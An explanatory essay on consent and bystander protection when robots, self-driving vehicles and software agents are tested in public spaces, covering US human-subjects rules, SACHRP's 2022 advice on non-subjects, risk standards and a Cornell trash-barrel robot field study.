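# Consent and protection of bystanders when autonomous agents are tested in shared spaces

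## Who counts as a bystander, and which rules apply

Companies and universities test robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents first in laboratories and then where people will use them, such as streets, shops, factories and websites. Trials in these settings reveal faults that laboratories cannot reproduce, but they also involve people who never agreed to take part. In the doctoral thesis *Prototype Ethics* (Delft University of Technology), Mollen (2025) gives the examples of self-driving cars on public roads, crime-predicting systems on nightlife streets and experiments on social media users, and argues that the field as a whole largely lacks ethics guidelines and independent oversight.

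Suppose a team is testing new navigation software on a small robot, and the robot suddenly stops on the pavement in front of a woman walking to her bus stop. She steps into the road to get round it, and its cameras film her. Nobody has asked her permission, and she may never learn that she was part of a test.

Bystanders' protection depends on which rules apply. Under the US rules for research on people, it depends on what the team wanted to find out and who funded the work. Workplace safety law covers bystanders who work for the robot's owner and are on the job at the time. Traffic rules determine whether the robot may use the pavement, regardless of what bystanders want.

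### The people, the places and the ways a test reaches them

The robot in this example is an autonomous agent, meaning a robot, vehicle or software system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps without a person approving each one. The tester is the university, company or public body that runs the test and is responsible for it. The woman is a bystander, a person whom a test can affect, physically or online, and who has not agreed to take part. People can also be bystanders at a distance. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), advice from the US government committee SACHRP, points out that the word "bystander" has the drawback of suggesting somebody standing nearby.

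A shared space is any place where an agent being tested meets people who are there for other reasons. Examples include pavements, airport halls, factory aisles and many places online. A code repository, where programmers publish software and propose changes to each other's work, is often open to any software agent with an account. An inbox belongs to one person, but anyone who has the address can send messages to it.

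A test can affect bystanders in four ways: it can put them at physical risk, record them, influence them or deceive them. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026), a guide that researchers in human-robot interaction compiled largely from their own field experience, mentions robots that stop abruptly and startle passers-by into dodging them. Physical encounters often involve recording too, since a robot that steers by camera films whoever is in front of it, even if nobody wants the footage. A software agent that argues in an online forum under a human name may both influence and deceive people.

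Finally, a test can take up people's time or create work for them. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) reports a field study of a robot that ran into uncertainties in a public place. In 15.5 hours, 29 passers-by chose to help it. A volunteer who maintains a code repository has less choice about a change that a software agent proposes, because she cannot tell whether it is worthless until she has read it.

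The law treats these effects unevenly. Safety and traffic rules deal with injury, while research rules deal with information and, to some extent, deception. Hardly any law covers a bystander who loses ten minutes to someone else's experiment.

### What consent is for, and why passers-by seldom give it

Informed consent is voluntary agreement that a person gives after learning what will happen and what the risks are. It gives people control over what others do to their bodies, what others find out about them, and whether they take part. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the main US rules on the matter, a researcher must normally explain the study's purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks. The researcher must also make clear that the person can refuse without penalty and stop at any time, and must give them enough opportunity to think it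 over. Someone who passes a robot in four seconds receives no such explanation or assurance and has no opportunity to consider whether to take part.

Mollen calls the underlying difficulty the identification problem. Researchers have certain obligations to the people in their studies that they can meet only if they know who those people are. In an open street they do not know, so the obligations go unmet even when everyone accepts them. The obstacle can be practical, as when nobody can list in advance who will cross a road, or conceptual, as when people disagree about who counts as affected.

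A tester who does not know who the bystanders are cannot get their consent, let them withdraw, tell them afterwards what happened, give extra protection to children, or compensate those who are harmed. Weighing risks against benefits also becomes guesswork, because the tester cannot add up the risks to an unknown number of people.

According to Mollen, how bad the problem gets depends on how much control the tester has over the setting. Some settings provide means of control, such as an online platform's list of accounts or a warehouse's staff roster, but a street has neither. By that measure, software agents seem to pose less of a problem when the tester chooses whom they contact. A tester who plans to send email already has every recipient's address and could ask for consent first. Asking would take up recipients' time, and people who know that a machine will be writing to them may answer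 differently, but these objections are weaker than showing that asking is impossible. If the agent picks its own recipients, the tester learns who they are only after the messages have gone out, and so cannot ask them first.

Field researchers have mostly worked without everyone's consent, and Liang and colleagues find no standard practice for work in public places. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of an airport's own cleaning robots, the researchers obtained written permission from the airport authority and consent from the cleaning staff who guided them. They put a sign on the robot and did not keep the camera on people who seemed uncomfortable. They judged it impractical to ask everyone who passed through. Neither their university nor the country where they filmed required ethics board approval for research outside biomedicine.

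The study in *Peek into the `White-Box'* had approval from the university's ethics committee. After people had met the robot, the researchers asked them for verbal consent to an interview, but they did not ask passers-by whom the camera caught incidentally. Consent given at that point can cover the interview but not the encounter, which has already happened.

A sign that people read can change the behaviour that researchers came to observe. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a social robot in a church, where some visitors read the information sign and then left the robot alone. Others saw somebody standing in front of the robot, reading, and decided not to wait. These are informal observations from a single pilot. Reading a sign also does not amount to consent, because a traveller who reads it and walks past the camera may be hurrying to catch a plane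 rather than agreeing to be recorded.

### Subjects and non-subjects in US law

The core of the US rules is called the Common Rule because many federal agencies have adopted the same text. Its definitions are in section 46.102 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Research is a "systematic investigation" designed to add to generalizable knowledge, and it can include testing and evaluation. A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by intervening or interacting with them, and then uses or studies it. They are also a subject if the researcher obtains or uses private information that can identify them. Intervention includes changing somebody's surroundings for the research.

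Suppose the robot on the pavement belongs to a university with a federal grant. In one study, the team measures how far the woman swerved to learn how much room people give the robot. She is a human subject because the team changed her surroundings, obtained information about her by doing so, and analysed it. In another study, the team tests whether a new braking program works on wet paving. It logs wheel speeds and stopping distances and keeps no information about anyone nearby. The woman meets the same robot and steps into the same road, and this study may well be the more dangerous of the two. But because the researchers have learned nothing about her, she is now a non-subject, a person exposed to the risk of research who does not meet the legal definition of a human subject.

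The difference also affects approval. The criteria that an ethics board must apply cover only risks to subjects, although SACHRP has urged boards to consider people beyond subjects. Being filmed does not necessarily change the woman's status either. Behaviour counts as private information where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording it, and few people can expect that on a city pavement.

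Some research on human subjects is exempt from full review. Research that only observes public behaviour, including on video, is exempt if, for instance, the researchers record it so that nobody can readily identify the people in it. This exemption is harder to apply when a team places a robot among pedestrians to see what they do, because the team is doing more than observing. A separate exemption covers brief, harmless interventions, but only with adults who agree beforehand, including to any deception. A team that studies how passers-by react to a robot without telling them first will therefore usually need a board's review and a waiver of consent, which lets the team omit some or all of the consent procedure under conditions set by the rules.

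Boards also ask whether a study involves more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal if the harm or discomfort that researchers expect is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. This standard suits questionnaires better than machines in traffic, because daily life on a busy road already includes some chance of death. A test vehicle that drove as well as the average motorist might therefore pass as minimal risk, even though one failure could kill someone. The definition also doesn't limit how many people a test may expose, so a fleet of robots that passes a million pedestrians can injure some of them even if the risk to each is too small to notice.

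### How far the US research rules reach

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that agency has adopted the rule. Institutions that do such research accept the terms in *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects*, from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The 2017 text lists the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense and Transportation among the adopters, and it includes research with any federal funding or other support. That covers much of university robotics.

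Most company tests do not fall under the Common Rule. Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) records that when the agencies revised the rule, they declined to extend it even to clinical trials without federal funding. The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for companies that test drugs and medical devices, but no equivalent federal research rule covers a company that pays for its own trial of a delivery robot or an email agent. Such a company could also argue that its trial is not legally research because the aim is to improve one product, not to add to general knowledge.

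Institutions could once tick a box on the assurance form to extend the Common Rule to all their non-exempt research on people, whoever paid for it. OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) set out a plan to remove the box. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) presented the new form as a way to cut paperwork and clarify that the regulations apply to research that HHS conducts or supports. HHS had put the form into use by late April 2026. Institutions may still apply the same standard to all their research through internal policy, according to CITI Program's *OHRP Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)*, an explainer from an ethics training provider, but OHRP will not oversee research covered only by that policy. A privately funded robot study at a university may thus go before a review board because the university requires it, with no federal office enforcing the requirement.

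Scholars disagree about whether companies deserve this freedom. Mollen quotes the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who holds that the ethical argument for regulating companies' research on social media users is at least as strong as that for regulating academics' research. Mollen also cites a contrasting view from Meyer, who argued in 2015 that companies' online experiments carry different moral obligations. Mollen wants oversight for both companies and academics but doubts that the existing rules can simply be extended. If individual consent were a firm requirement, testers would need a good reason for every exception, or much testing in public would have to stop. Mollen proposes writing new norms that fit such tests, but the difficult work of deciding their content remains.

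### What each body of rules asks

A research ethics board judges whether a study's risks to its subjects are as low as sound design allows, whether the expected benefits and knowledge justify those risks, whether subjects are chosen fairly and whether they will consent. In the United States this board is called an institutional review board (IRB). It has at least five members, including one from outside the institution, and it can suspend approval of a study after unexpected serious harm to subjects. The system grew out of scandals in biomedical and behavioural research, and it protects the people whom such researchers study. Under the rules, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so a board reviewing one delivery robot should not weigh what a pavement full of them would be like.

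Workplace safety law places a duty on the employer, who in the United States must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm to employees. An employer testing a robot in a warehouse must control its hazards as it would those of a forklift, whether or not the trial counts as research. Consent has little role because a worker cannot waive the employer's duty. Since this law protects employees, a customer or delivery driver in the same aisle may have to rely on other law.

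Traffic permits and product rules regulate the machine. Before a vehicle is tested in traffic, an authority may require evidence that it is roadworthy, proof of insurance, and a trained person who can take over, though the details vary from place to place. Product liability mostly applies after a product has injured someone, who need not be the buyer. These rules protect road users and the general public, and in that respect they suit bystanders better than research ethics does. But they don't require anyone to ask bystanders for consent. The authority decides for them, which is at best a loose form of collective consent, in which representatives such as a union or an elected city government agree on behalf of a group. Vehicle permits also don't cover software agents, which can start writing to strangers as soon as a tester gives them an account.

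## The US advice on protecting people who are not research subjects

A review board can overlook the woman who stepped into the road if the robot's team measures braking distances instead of her path. In March 2022 the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel that advised the US health secretary, considered people in her position. Its subcommittee had to say how far boards should consider risks to people who are not subjects when reviewing research on human subjects.

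SACHRP advised that boards should identify risks to people who are not research subjects and try to minimise them, within limits. The committee had medicine in mind, and most of its examples concern infections, drugs, radiation or stigma. None involves a robot, so applying the advice to autonomous agents takes some interpretation.

### The gap and the people in it

The US rules mention people other than subjects in two places. Review boards must have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve "risks to subjects or others", and they must weigh risks to fetuses and newborns in studies with pregnant women. The criteria for approving a study refer only to subjects. If a robot in an approved study unexpectedly breaks a passer-by's wrist, the researchers have to report it, even though the board had no duty to consider risks to passers-by when it approved the study.

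The rules don't forbid review boards from considering risks to people who are not research subjects, and SACHRP says many boards routinely do, though it gave no count. WCG, a commercial operator of review boards, describes its own practice in *Best practices for protecting non-participants in human gene transfer clinical trials*. In these trials, an engineered virus may spread from a patient to relatives or nurses.

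SACHRP's definition of non-subjects includes people who are likely to be exposed to research risk, and people about whom researchers collect information solely to check on their exposure. Suppose a robot bumps a pedestrian, and the research team takes her name and phones her a week later to ask about the bruise. She remains a non-subject because the team is calling to check on her safety, not to produce generalizable knowledge. If the team compiles information from a hundred such calls for a systematic study of robot injuries, she may become a subject.

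The committee rejected the words "bystander", "third party" and "incidental". The last two can make the people sound less important. "Bystander" would hardly fit relatives who learn of their own genetic risk from somebody else's test, yet they are non-subjects too. A stranger who gets an email from a software agent on another continent therefore fits the definition of a non-subject, just as a pedestrian does.

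SACHRP cited the Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee as a precedent for taking responsibility for people other than research subjects. From 1975, the government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from men in the study.

### Four dimensions of risk, and a threshold

SACHRP asked boards to describe a risk to non-subjects along four dimensions, including probability, magnitude (how severe the harm would be) and foreseeability. A harm is foreseeable if researchers could have predicted it, for instance from earlier trials of something similar. The committee separated foreseeability from probability because people can foresee an unlikely accident, and a harm that nobody could have predicted may turn out to be common.

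Causal proximity is how directly the harm follows from the research. If researchers infect a volunteer who then passes the disease to a relative at home, the relative's illness is causally close to the research. If the relative then takes an unusual drug for the illness and has a rare reaction to it, SACHRP counts the reaction as remote, because the drug caused it. Even serious and common harms fall outside a board's concern if they are secondary effects that depend on further events.

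This dimension is the hardest to apply to autonomous agents. A robot that runs over a foot causes a proximate harm. The case is less clear when a robot blocks the pavement and a van hits the woman who walks round it. She walked round because of the robot, but the collision also required a van and perhaps a careless driver. A board that called this harm remote would overlook one of the more obvious dangers of putting a machine on a pavement. Harm from software also often depends on somebody else's decision, as when an agent publishes a false claim about a man and his employer believes it, so a strict reading would leave much of that harm unreviewed.

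SACHRP recommended that boards review risks to non-subjects only when those risks are more than minimal. This keeps boards from reviewing trivial risks, but it relies on the daily-life standard, which is weak on busy roads. A board must also estimate a risk before it can tell whether the risk deserves review, and it may have little to base that estimate on when the machine is new.

The risk from being recorded can vary greatly from person to person. In *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* (2017), a Latino participant worried that a location tracker might create legal risks for undocumented people travelling with its wearer. SACHRP wanted researchers to reduce the risk wherever a recording could expose non-subjects to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. Someone testing a robot cannot tell which passers-by a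 video could harm, so blurring every face is safer than estimating the risk to an average passer-by.

SACHRP did not recommend requiring consent from non-subjects. A board may look for ways to inform them, or it may decide that the exposure is too small to need disclosure, or that disclosure is impracticable or would harm a subject. SACHRP said boards have the most responsibility for people who do not know about a risk and cannot protect themselves from it. A pedestrian who does not know that an approaching car is running new software fits that description well.

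### The charge of overreach

Researchers sometimes complain of "mission creep", meaning that review boards keep taking on tasks beyond their original purpose. SACHRP accepted that this happens and can distract boards from protecting subjects. It replied that a heavy workload justifies limiting the new task but not ignoring people at risk. Besides the minimal-risk threshold, it told boards to leave out speculative long-term effects and to rely on other committees with more expertise. Many institutions already have, for example, a radiation safety committee and a biosafety committee for work with hazardous organisms.

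That division of labour suits a hospital better than a robotics department, because none of the specialist bodies SACHRP listed deals with machines in public places. A board made up mostly of physicians and psychologists might recognise that a robot could knock someone over but have nobody to ask whether its braking software is good enough.

SACHRP had gone further in its 2016 advice on cluster randomised trials, in which researchers assign whole groups, such as villages or hospital wards, to one treatment or another. It recommended that boards treat everyone exposed to the intervention as a subject, including people from whom the researchers collect no data. If a university places delivery robots in ten neighbourhoods, keeps them out of ten others and compares the number of falls, the 2016 advice makes residents who meet the robots subjects. Under the 2022 advice, residents are non-subjects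 if the university runs the same robots in one neighbourhood and studies only the brakes. It is hard to see why the study design should matter so much when the robots could injure residents in either case.

### What the health department did with the advice

The health department had already shown some interest in the question. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) summarizes a workshop on whether review boards had a role in addressing such risk. Diekema (2022), SACHRP's chair, submitted the finished advice in the *March 17, 2022 Letter to the HHS Secretary*, within a week of the committee's vote.

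HHS publishes SACHRP's documents with a notice that they are advisory and do not represent official policy. The department does not appear to have turned this advice into policy. In spring 2026, OHRP's guidance index had no document on reviewing risks to non-subjects. The closest item was 2007 guidance on reporting unanticipated problems. Between the advice and May 2026, HHS listed five requests for comments on draft guidance. They covered topics such as consent forms and tissue biopsies, and none concerned non-subjects.

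HHS terminated the committee on 31 March 2025. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, OHRP shrank that spring to about ten employees, compared with about 40 when fully staffed. Boards can still follow the advice, but a tester whose board ignores it breaks no federal rule.

### Whether researchers owe bystanders the same consent

Bioethicists disagree about whether review boards should consider people who are not research subjects. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* (2008) describes some writers who doubted that boards should, because the regulations mention only subjects, and others who thought the duty to avoid causing harm was reason enough. Official documents also differ. In *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, Eyal, Kimmelman and colleagues (2019) found that some guidelines and regulations barely consider bystanders, while others protect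 them more than participants. One reason to give bystanders stronger protection is that participants, unlike bystanders, have agreed to the risk.

The case for equal treatment is clearest in human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or a vaccine. Volunteers are told about the dangers and can refuse, but US rules give no such right to a neighbour who might catch the disease from a volunteer, and they set no specific limit on the neighbour's risk. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026) cites the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds this difference hard to reconcile with the apparent moral equality of the two people. If the two are morally equal, researchers could extend the volunteer's protections to the neighbour.

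*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports that some ethicists think researchers should seek consent from each person at risk or from the local community. Requiring individual consent would let any one resident block a study that could help thousands. Community consent avoids that problem, but someone must decide who speaks for the community and what happens to those who disagree. Researchers can also avoid the question of whose consent to seek by isolating infected volunteers until the risk to outsiders is close to zero, but this shifts the burden to the volunteers. The equivalent for robots is a fenced test track, where testers learn less about operating on streets.

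Opponents of equal consent start from the distinction between using people and harming them as a side effect. In a standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill people living nearby, and another kills the same number of civilians to terrify the rest of the population. Many people judge the second pilot more harshly because that pilot's plan depends on the deaths.

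Researchers need their subjects. A drug trial without patients produces no data, and consent helps turn the use of a patient's body into cooperation. A neighbour who is not a subject contributes nothing, and the trial would go just as well if she were away. On this view, researchers owe her the same care that builders owe people walking beneath a crane, but they do not need her consent.

The argument explains why a volunteer can complain of being used without permission when the neighbour cannot. But it doesn't make the neighbour's illness any less serious, so anyone who relies on it still has to show that the risk to the neighbour is proportionate to what the study may achieve, and that the researchers could not easily have reduced that risk.

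### A passer-by whose reaction is the data

The side-effect argument does not excuse a robot study from asking passers-by for consent if the study needs them for its results. A team that measures stopping distances on wet paving could work on an empty street, since pedestrians are only a hazard to avoid. But a team that measures how far people swerve is using the pedestrians, because their movements are its data. The same is true of field studies that leave passers-by unasked, such as those with trash barrel robots in New York plazas.

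Investigators in a drug trial don't want their patients to suffer liver damage, but they must still obtain consent because they expose patients to that danger in the course of using them. So it isn't enough for a defender to answer that the team uses only her reaction and doesn't want her to trip, which would make any injury a side effect. If that answer were sound, it would also remove much of the case for consent in medicine.

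Many robot tests fall between these examples. Suppose a company has finished its track tests and now wants to know whether its navigation software can handle real crowds. It records only the robot's errors and keeps no information about anyone. Under US law the pedestrians are not subjects, yet the company chose the street because they are there, stepping out of doorways and stopping without warning, and it uses them as unpaid test obstacles. Their legal status depends on whose data the tester keeps, even though the moral distinction is whether the tester needs them. A good deal of testing in shared spaces therefore uses people whom the law does not count as subjects.

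This does not make every such test wrong. Using someone's sidestep for two seconds is minor, and most people would probably not mind. But the tester can no longer claim that bystanders have nothing to do with the test, or that it owes them only ordinary care.

### Minimal risk or reasonable risk

If testers cannot ask everyone for consent, they need a limit on the risk they may impose without it. The research rules and the general law of accidents set different limits.

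Research rules generally allow only minimal risk for subjects who have not consented. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* (2025) compared guidelines and found this condition in every one it examined. Some guidelines count only the risk that the research adds to what the person would have faced anyway. On a street, this can lead to a different conclusion from the daily-life standard. A test car that carries parcels in place of an ordinary van may add little risk or even reduce it, but if the car is circling the block to collect mileage, the research adds all of the risk it poses.

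The test in US accident law is whether a risk was reasonable. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose that a robot will pass 200,000 people during a trial and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury. A board considering the risk to one pedestrian might well call it minimal. But the expected number of injuries is 0.2, and at $500,000 per injury, the expected loss is $100,000. A second sensor that costs $20,000 and halves the danger would save $50,000, so omitting it would be negligent. The reasonableness standard is stricter in this case because it takes into account the sum of many small risks and how inexpensively they can be reduced. Where precautions are expensive and the activity is valuable, the standard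 can be more lenient, and may allow a risk to a few people that no board would call minimal.

Supporters of the minimal-risk limit can argue that bystanders should be treated consistently with research subjects. Subjects who have not consented get this protection, and bystanders who face the same danger have had no more chance to refuse. Opponents can reply that drivers and builders routinely impose reasonable risks on strangers, and that it would be odd to hold a university's van to a stricter limit than a shop's. Consistency alone cannot settle the matter, because one could remove the difference by raising the limit for subjects instead of lowering it for bystanders.

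The choice between a minimal-risk limit and a reasonableness standard depends partly on who weighs the benefits against the danger. Courts usually judge reasonableness after an injury. Before a test, the tester makes the estimate, and a company that expects to profit from its robot has a motive to overrate the benefits and underrate the danger. The minimal-risk limit is crude, but it leaves less room for such skewed estimates. A reasonableness standard would be easier to defend if somebody independent made the estimate before the test began.

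### A separate review for risky studies

One proposal for independent review came from a dispute over the Zika virus. In 2016 scientists proposed infecting healthy volunteers to speed up work on a vaccine. The volunteers might have passed the virus to others through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes. According to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, an expert panel concluded that such a trial could be ethical in principle if subjects and bystanders were adequately protected. The panel found the trial unjustified at the time because it was unclear that the results would bring a vaccine much closer.

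Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues drew on their work for that panel in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018). They argued that existing oversight deals poorly with risks to bystanders and with studies that put participants at substantial risk without offsetting direct benefit and whose value to society depends on circumstances. In UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, Seema Shah said of the problem that "no one is on the hook". She said some scientists notice a risk to outsiders but do nothing because they cannot work out how to address it.

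The group wanted research funders to take the lead. Funders would set up a national database of reviewers, including ethicists, clinicians, scientists, policy experts and patient representatives. Funders would also screen proposals for either a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves or a contentious risk combined with a social value that depends heavily on circumstances. A small panel of reviewers from the database would examine the flagged proposals, judge their merit and recommend precautions. Its opinion would be public.

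Four years after the 2018 plan, SACHRP instead gave the main responsibility to existing boards, with help from specialists. The 2018 plan has two advantages for autonomous agents: a national pool could include robotics engineers whom a local board lacks, and residents could learn something about the risk from a published opinion. But the plan relies on funders, so a company that pays for its own road tests would review itself. The threshold of substantial risk would also exclude most pavement robots and nearly all deceptive emails.

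### Coupling and the limits of consent

Mollen, who writes about technology testing, counts as a subject anyone who is influenced or observed in a test, whether or not the person knows or agrees. He would therefore count the woman on the pavement as a subject in both the braking study and the swerving study. His account does not use SACHRP's separate category of non-subjects.

He argues that all such tests involve coupling, which means that a person can no longer choose or reject one option without the other. Before the robot arrived, a person could walk down the street without taking part in an experiment. Now she must take part or stay off the street.

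How much this matters depends on how important the options are and how much control the person has over the coupling. Mollen's most demanding example is the live-in laboratory, a home fitted with experimental technology whose residents are research subjects and can leave the study only by moving out. Research ethics normally gives subjects the right to withdraw without penalty, and Mollen argues that losing one's home is a penalty. A pedestrian who avoids a robot by taking the next street gives up much less.

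Testers and authorities can apply this idea by asking what someone must give up to stay out of the test. A robot on one of five parallel streets raises less concern than one at the only entrance to a clinic. An agent that posts in a hobby forum is easier to avoid than one on a website where people have to apply for benefits.

Coupling is not unique to research, though. Roadworks and new bus lanes also attach unwanted things to the use of a street, and nobody thinks they require individual consent. Coupling alone therefore cannot show that a test wrongs anyone. But what people must give up to avoid a test can still matter morally, and Mollen makes the degree of concern depend on the options at stake.

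Coupling makes it hard for people to withdraw, and the identification problem can make it impossible. More control over the space could help, for example a gate where staff explain the test and take names. But testers use the street because they do not control it, and the more they restrict and record who enters, the less they learn about how the machine copes in uncontrolled spaces. Because of this conflict between consent and useful results, Mollen thinks that testers could not adopt laboratory norms without severely altering what they do.

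He does not take this as a reason to exempt testers from the oversight that scientists face. He considers four differences that might justify an exemption and rejects them all: the potential for harm, the research setting, the goal of the work and the researcher's role. He adds that unequal rules give organisations an incentive to move their experiments to places without oversight.

The best reply to Mollen is that research ethics has long dealt with missing consent. Under the Common Rule, a review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done otherwise, and the waiver does not harm subjects' rights and welfare. If the study uses identifiable information, the researchers must also show that they could not practicably do the study without it. Where appropriate, they must inform people afterwards. Ethicists have also had to consider whole populations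 because of cluster trials. Mollen distinguishes broad principles, such as respect for autonomy, from the detailed norms that implement them, such as informed consent. When consent is impossible, respect for autonomy can still support a visible notice, an easy detour and prompt deletion of footage. On this reply, existing ethics is enough for tests in public, but the exceptions need to be used more widely and more testers need to be required to apply for them.

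The reply seems right for low-risk studies. A board can waive consent for a test of a slow robot in a plaza and set sensible conditions, although telling people afterwards is difficult if nobody knows who they were. The reply fails once the risk is more than minimal. A board cannot waive consent for a test of a fast vehicle that might kill someone, and the tester cannot obtain consent from everyone on the road, so applying research norms strictly would forbid a test that traffic authorities may permit. Mollen's case for different norms is strongest here, though the norms need not be wholly new. Aviation authorities set numerical limits on the danger to people beneath drones and rockets without needing to know who those people are.

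## Trash barrel robots in New York plazas

Review boards can relax the consent rules for low-risk studies. A Cornell University team relied on this when it sent two motorised trash barrels among people sitting in New York plazas. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes running the robots for about 20 hours in the summers of 2022 and 2023, at Astor Place in Manhattan and Albee Square in Brooklyn. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) analyses the ten hours at Astor Place to learn how people worked out what the robots were and what to do with them. The two papers describe the consent procedure in enough detail to check it against the federal rule.

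### Two barrels and their hidden operators

The team first proposed robotic chairs that would invite people to sit down. They chose trash barrels instead because moving chairs might have hurt someone, and the plaza's managers thought barrels would be more useful, since visitors often left rubbish on the tables even with a bin nearby. The robots were ordinary 32-gallon barrels, a blue one for recycling and a grey one for landfill, mounted on parts from old hoverboards. Each carried a 360-degree camera in plain view. Two more cameras, high on a coffee shop wall, covered the whole plaza at Astor Place, and most people did not notice them.

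The robots seemed to drive themselves, but two researchers at the edge of the seating area steered them with small gamepads. Roboticists call this use of hidden operators a Wizard-of-Oz study. The operators had instructions not to run into anyone or accelerate towards people close by. When one robot got stuck on uneven ground, the other pushed it free, which kept up the appearance that both were autonomous. After an encounter ended, a third researcher asked the people involved for a short interview.

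The motors ran only while an operator held down a button. In early tests, a robot that drove out of range kept carrying out its last command, so the team added a safeguard that cut the motors after one second without a signal. The robots had no emergency button for the public, so a bystander who wanted to stop one would have had to find the hidden operators.

The business improvement districts that manage the two plazas gave permission, and the team took out insurance against accidental damage. The districts' permission is at best a loose form of collective consent, since they manage an area on behalf of local businesses and property owners, and many of the people crossing a plaza are neither. The choice of site also affected how people reacted. When the team moved temporarily to a triangular traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle, many people complained, and some said the robots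 put people at risk.

### What people made of the robots

At Astor Place the researchers counted 274 interactions and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. Many people enjoyed the robots. People waved, whistled or held up rubbish to call one over, and some took the robot's wobble on bumpy paving as a "yes". A woman who had already used one showed a stranger how it worked by talking to it politely and waiting for it to answer.

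People also wanted to know who had put the robots there. One girl asked a man standing nearby whose trash cans they were, but he didn't know. A French couple suspected a prank and played along, and someone else guessed that the robots were an art project. Bu and colleagues concluded that people's ideas about who was running the robots, and why, affected whether and how they wanted to interact with them.

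Fourteen people raised concerns about the cameras. One called them "kind of intrusive and perhaps non-consensual", and another asked whether anyone kept the footage. A man who kept asking pedestrians who was behind the robots pulled one to the ground. Based on the video, the researchers assume he took it for a surveillance device. Fourteen is probably an undercount, since people who disliked the robots tended to leave or refuse an interview.

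The researchers recommend that future robots carry signs or symbols showing who owns them and what happens to the footage. They had deliberately left this information out to see how people would manage without it.

### The consent procedure

Cornell's review board let the team leave out parts of informed consent because it found that the study posed no more than minimal risk, that the team could not practicably do it with the usual consent, and that changing the consent procedure would not harm people's rights and welfare. The team put up no flyers, because these might have kept people away or attracted others who came just for the robots.

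After people interacted with a robot, the interviewer asked them for spoken consent to an interview and to the use of their footage, and recorded their answers. The researchers did not ask for signatures, reasoning that a signed form would be the only record linking a person to the study. That reason is weak, because the cameras had already recorded faces and voices. The team did not ask for consent from passers-by it considered only incidentally involved.

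The number of people who gave consent is unclear. In the field notes, Bu and colleagues describe interviewing everyone who interacted with the robots in any way, but the 2025 paper calls this unrealistic and reports far fewer interviews than interactions. Some of the 274 interactions were only implicit, some people interacted more than once, and others may have agreed to the use of footage without an interview. Even so, the team probably analysed many encounters without anyone's agreement. The man who pulled down the robot walked away, and his encounter is one of three that the paper describes in detail.

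The line between participants and passers-by is also less clear than the procedure implies. The field notes advise interviewers to watch for people who quietly avoid a robot, because leaving them out would bias the results. Someone who takes a wide path round a barrel is then a source of data, even though she may look like a passer-by whom nobody needs to ask, so the side-effect argument does not apply to her.

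### The paragraph that the papers cite

Both papers cite section 46.116(e)(2) of the federal rule as the basis for the altered consent. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), that paragraph covers research on public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials conduct or approve, such as a study of a new way to claim benefits. A university study of trash barrel robots does not fit this description. The general provision is the next paragraph, 46.116(f). The board's three findings match conditions in (f)(3), whereas paragraph (e) does not require that the risk be minimal.

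The difference is most likely a slip, because (e)(2) and (f)(2) have almost the same wording. An old edition does not explain it, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) put the general waiver at 46.116(d), and the Cornell papers link to the same online text as HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The error is in the papers and does not show that the board applied the wrong test.

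A second, more substantial difficulty is that (f)(2) lets a board alter what researchers tell people, but not the requirement to obtain consent before involving them. Consent obtained after the encounter therefore cannot count as an alteration of the usual procedure. The board would have had to waive consent for the encounter altogether under (f)(1), and the later request would be an extra courtesy. The conditions are the same either way, so the board could have approved the same study. But the phrase "altered consent" makes the procedure sound closer to ordinary consent than it was.

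The rule may not have legally bound the fieldwork. The field notes list no US federal funder, though the 2025 paper acknowledges a grant from the National Science Foundation. If no federal money supported the fieldwork, the board was probably applying the federal criteria as university policy.

### The five conditions for a waiver

Paragraph (f)(3) sets five conditions, and a board must find and document that a study meets them all.

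The research must involve no more than minimal risk to the subjects. The operators' instructions and the automatic cut-off support a finding of minimal risk for the two plazas, where people had room to step aside. The support is weaker for the traffic island, where the robots got in the way of people's usual routes. The researchers saw a breach of confidentiality as the main risk. The team shares its data with other researchers on request, and footage of a man swearing and knocking over a robot could embarrass him or cause him more serious harm.

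It must also be impracticable to carry out the research without the waiver. This condition gives the team its best argument, because it wanted to observe how people make sense of a robot that nobody has explained to them, and explaining the robot beforehand would have made that impossible. But the argument justifies withholding only the information that would have spoiled the study. A sign saying that cameras were recording would not have revealed the purpose of the barrels or the hidden operators.

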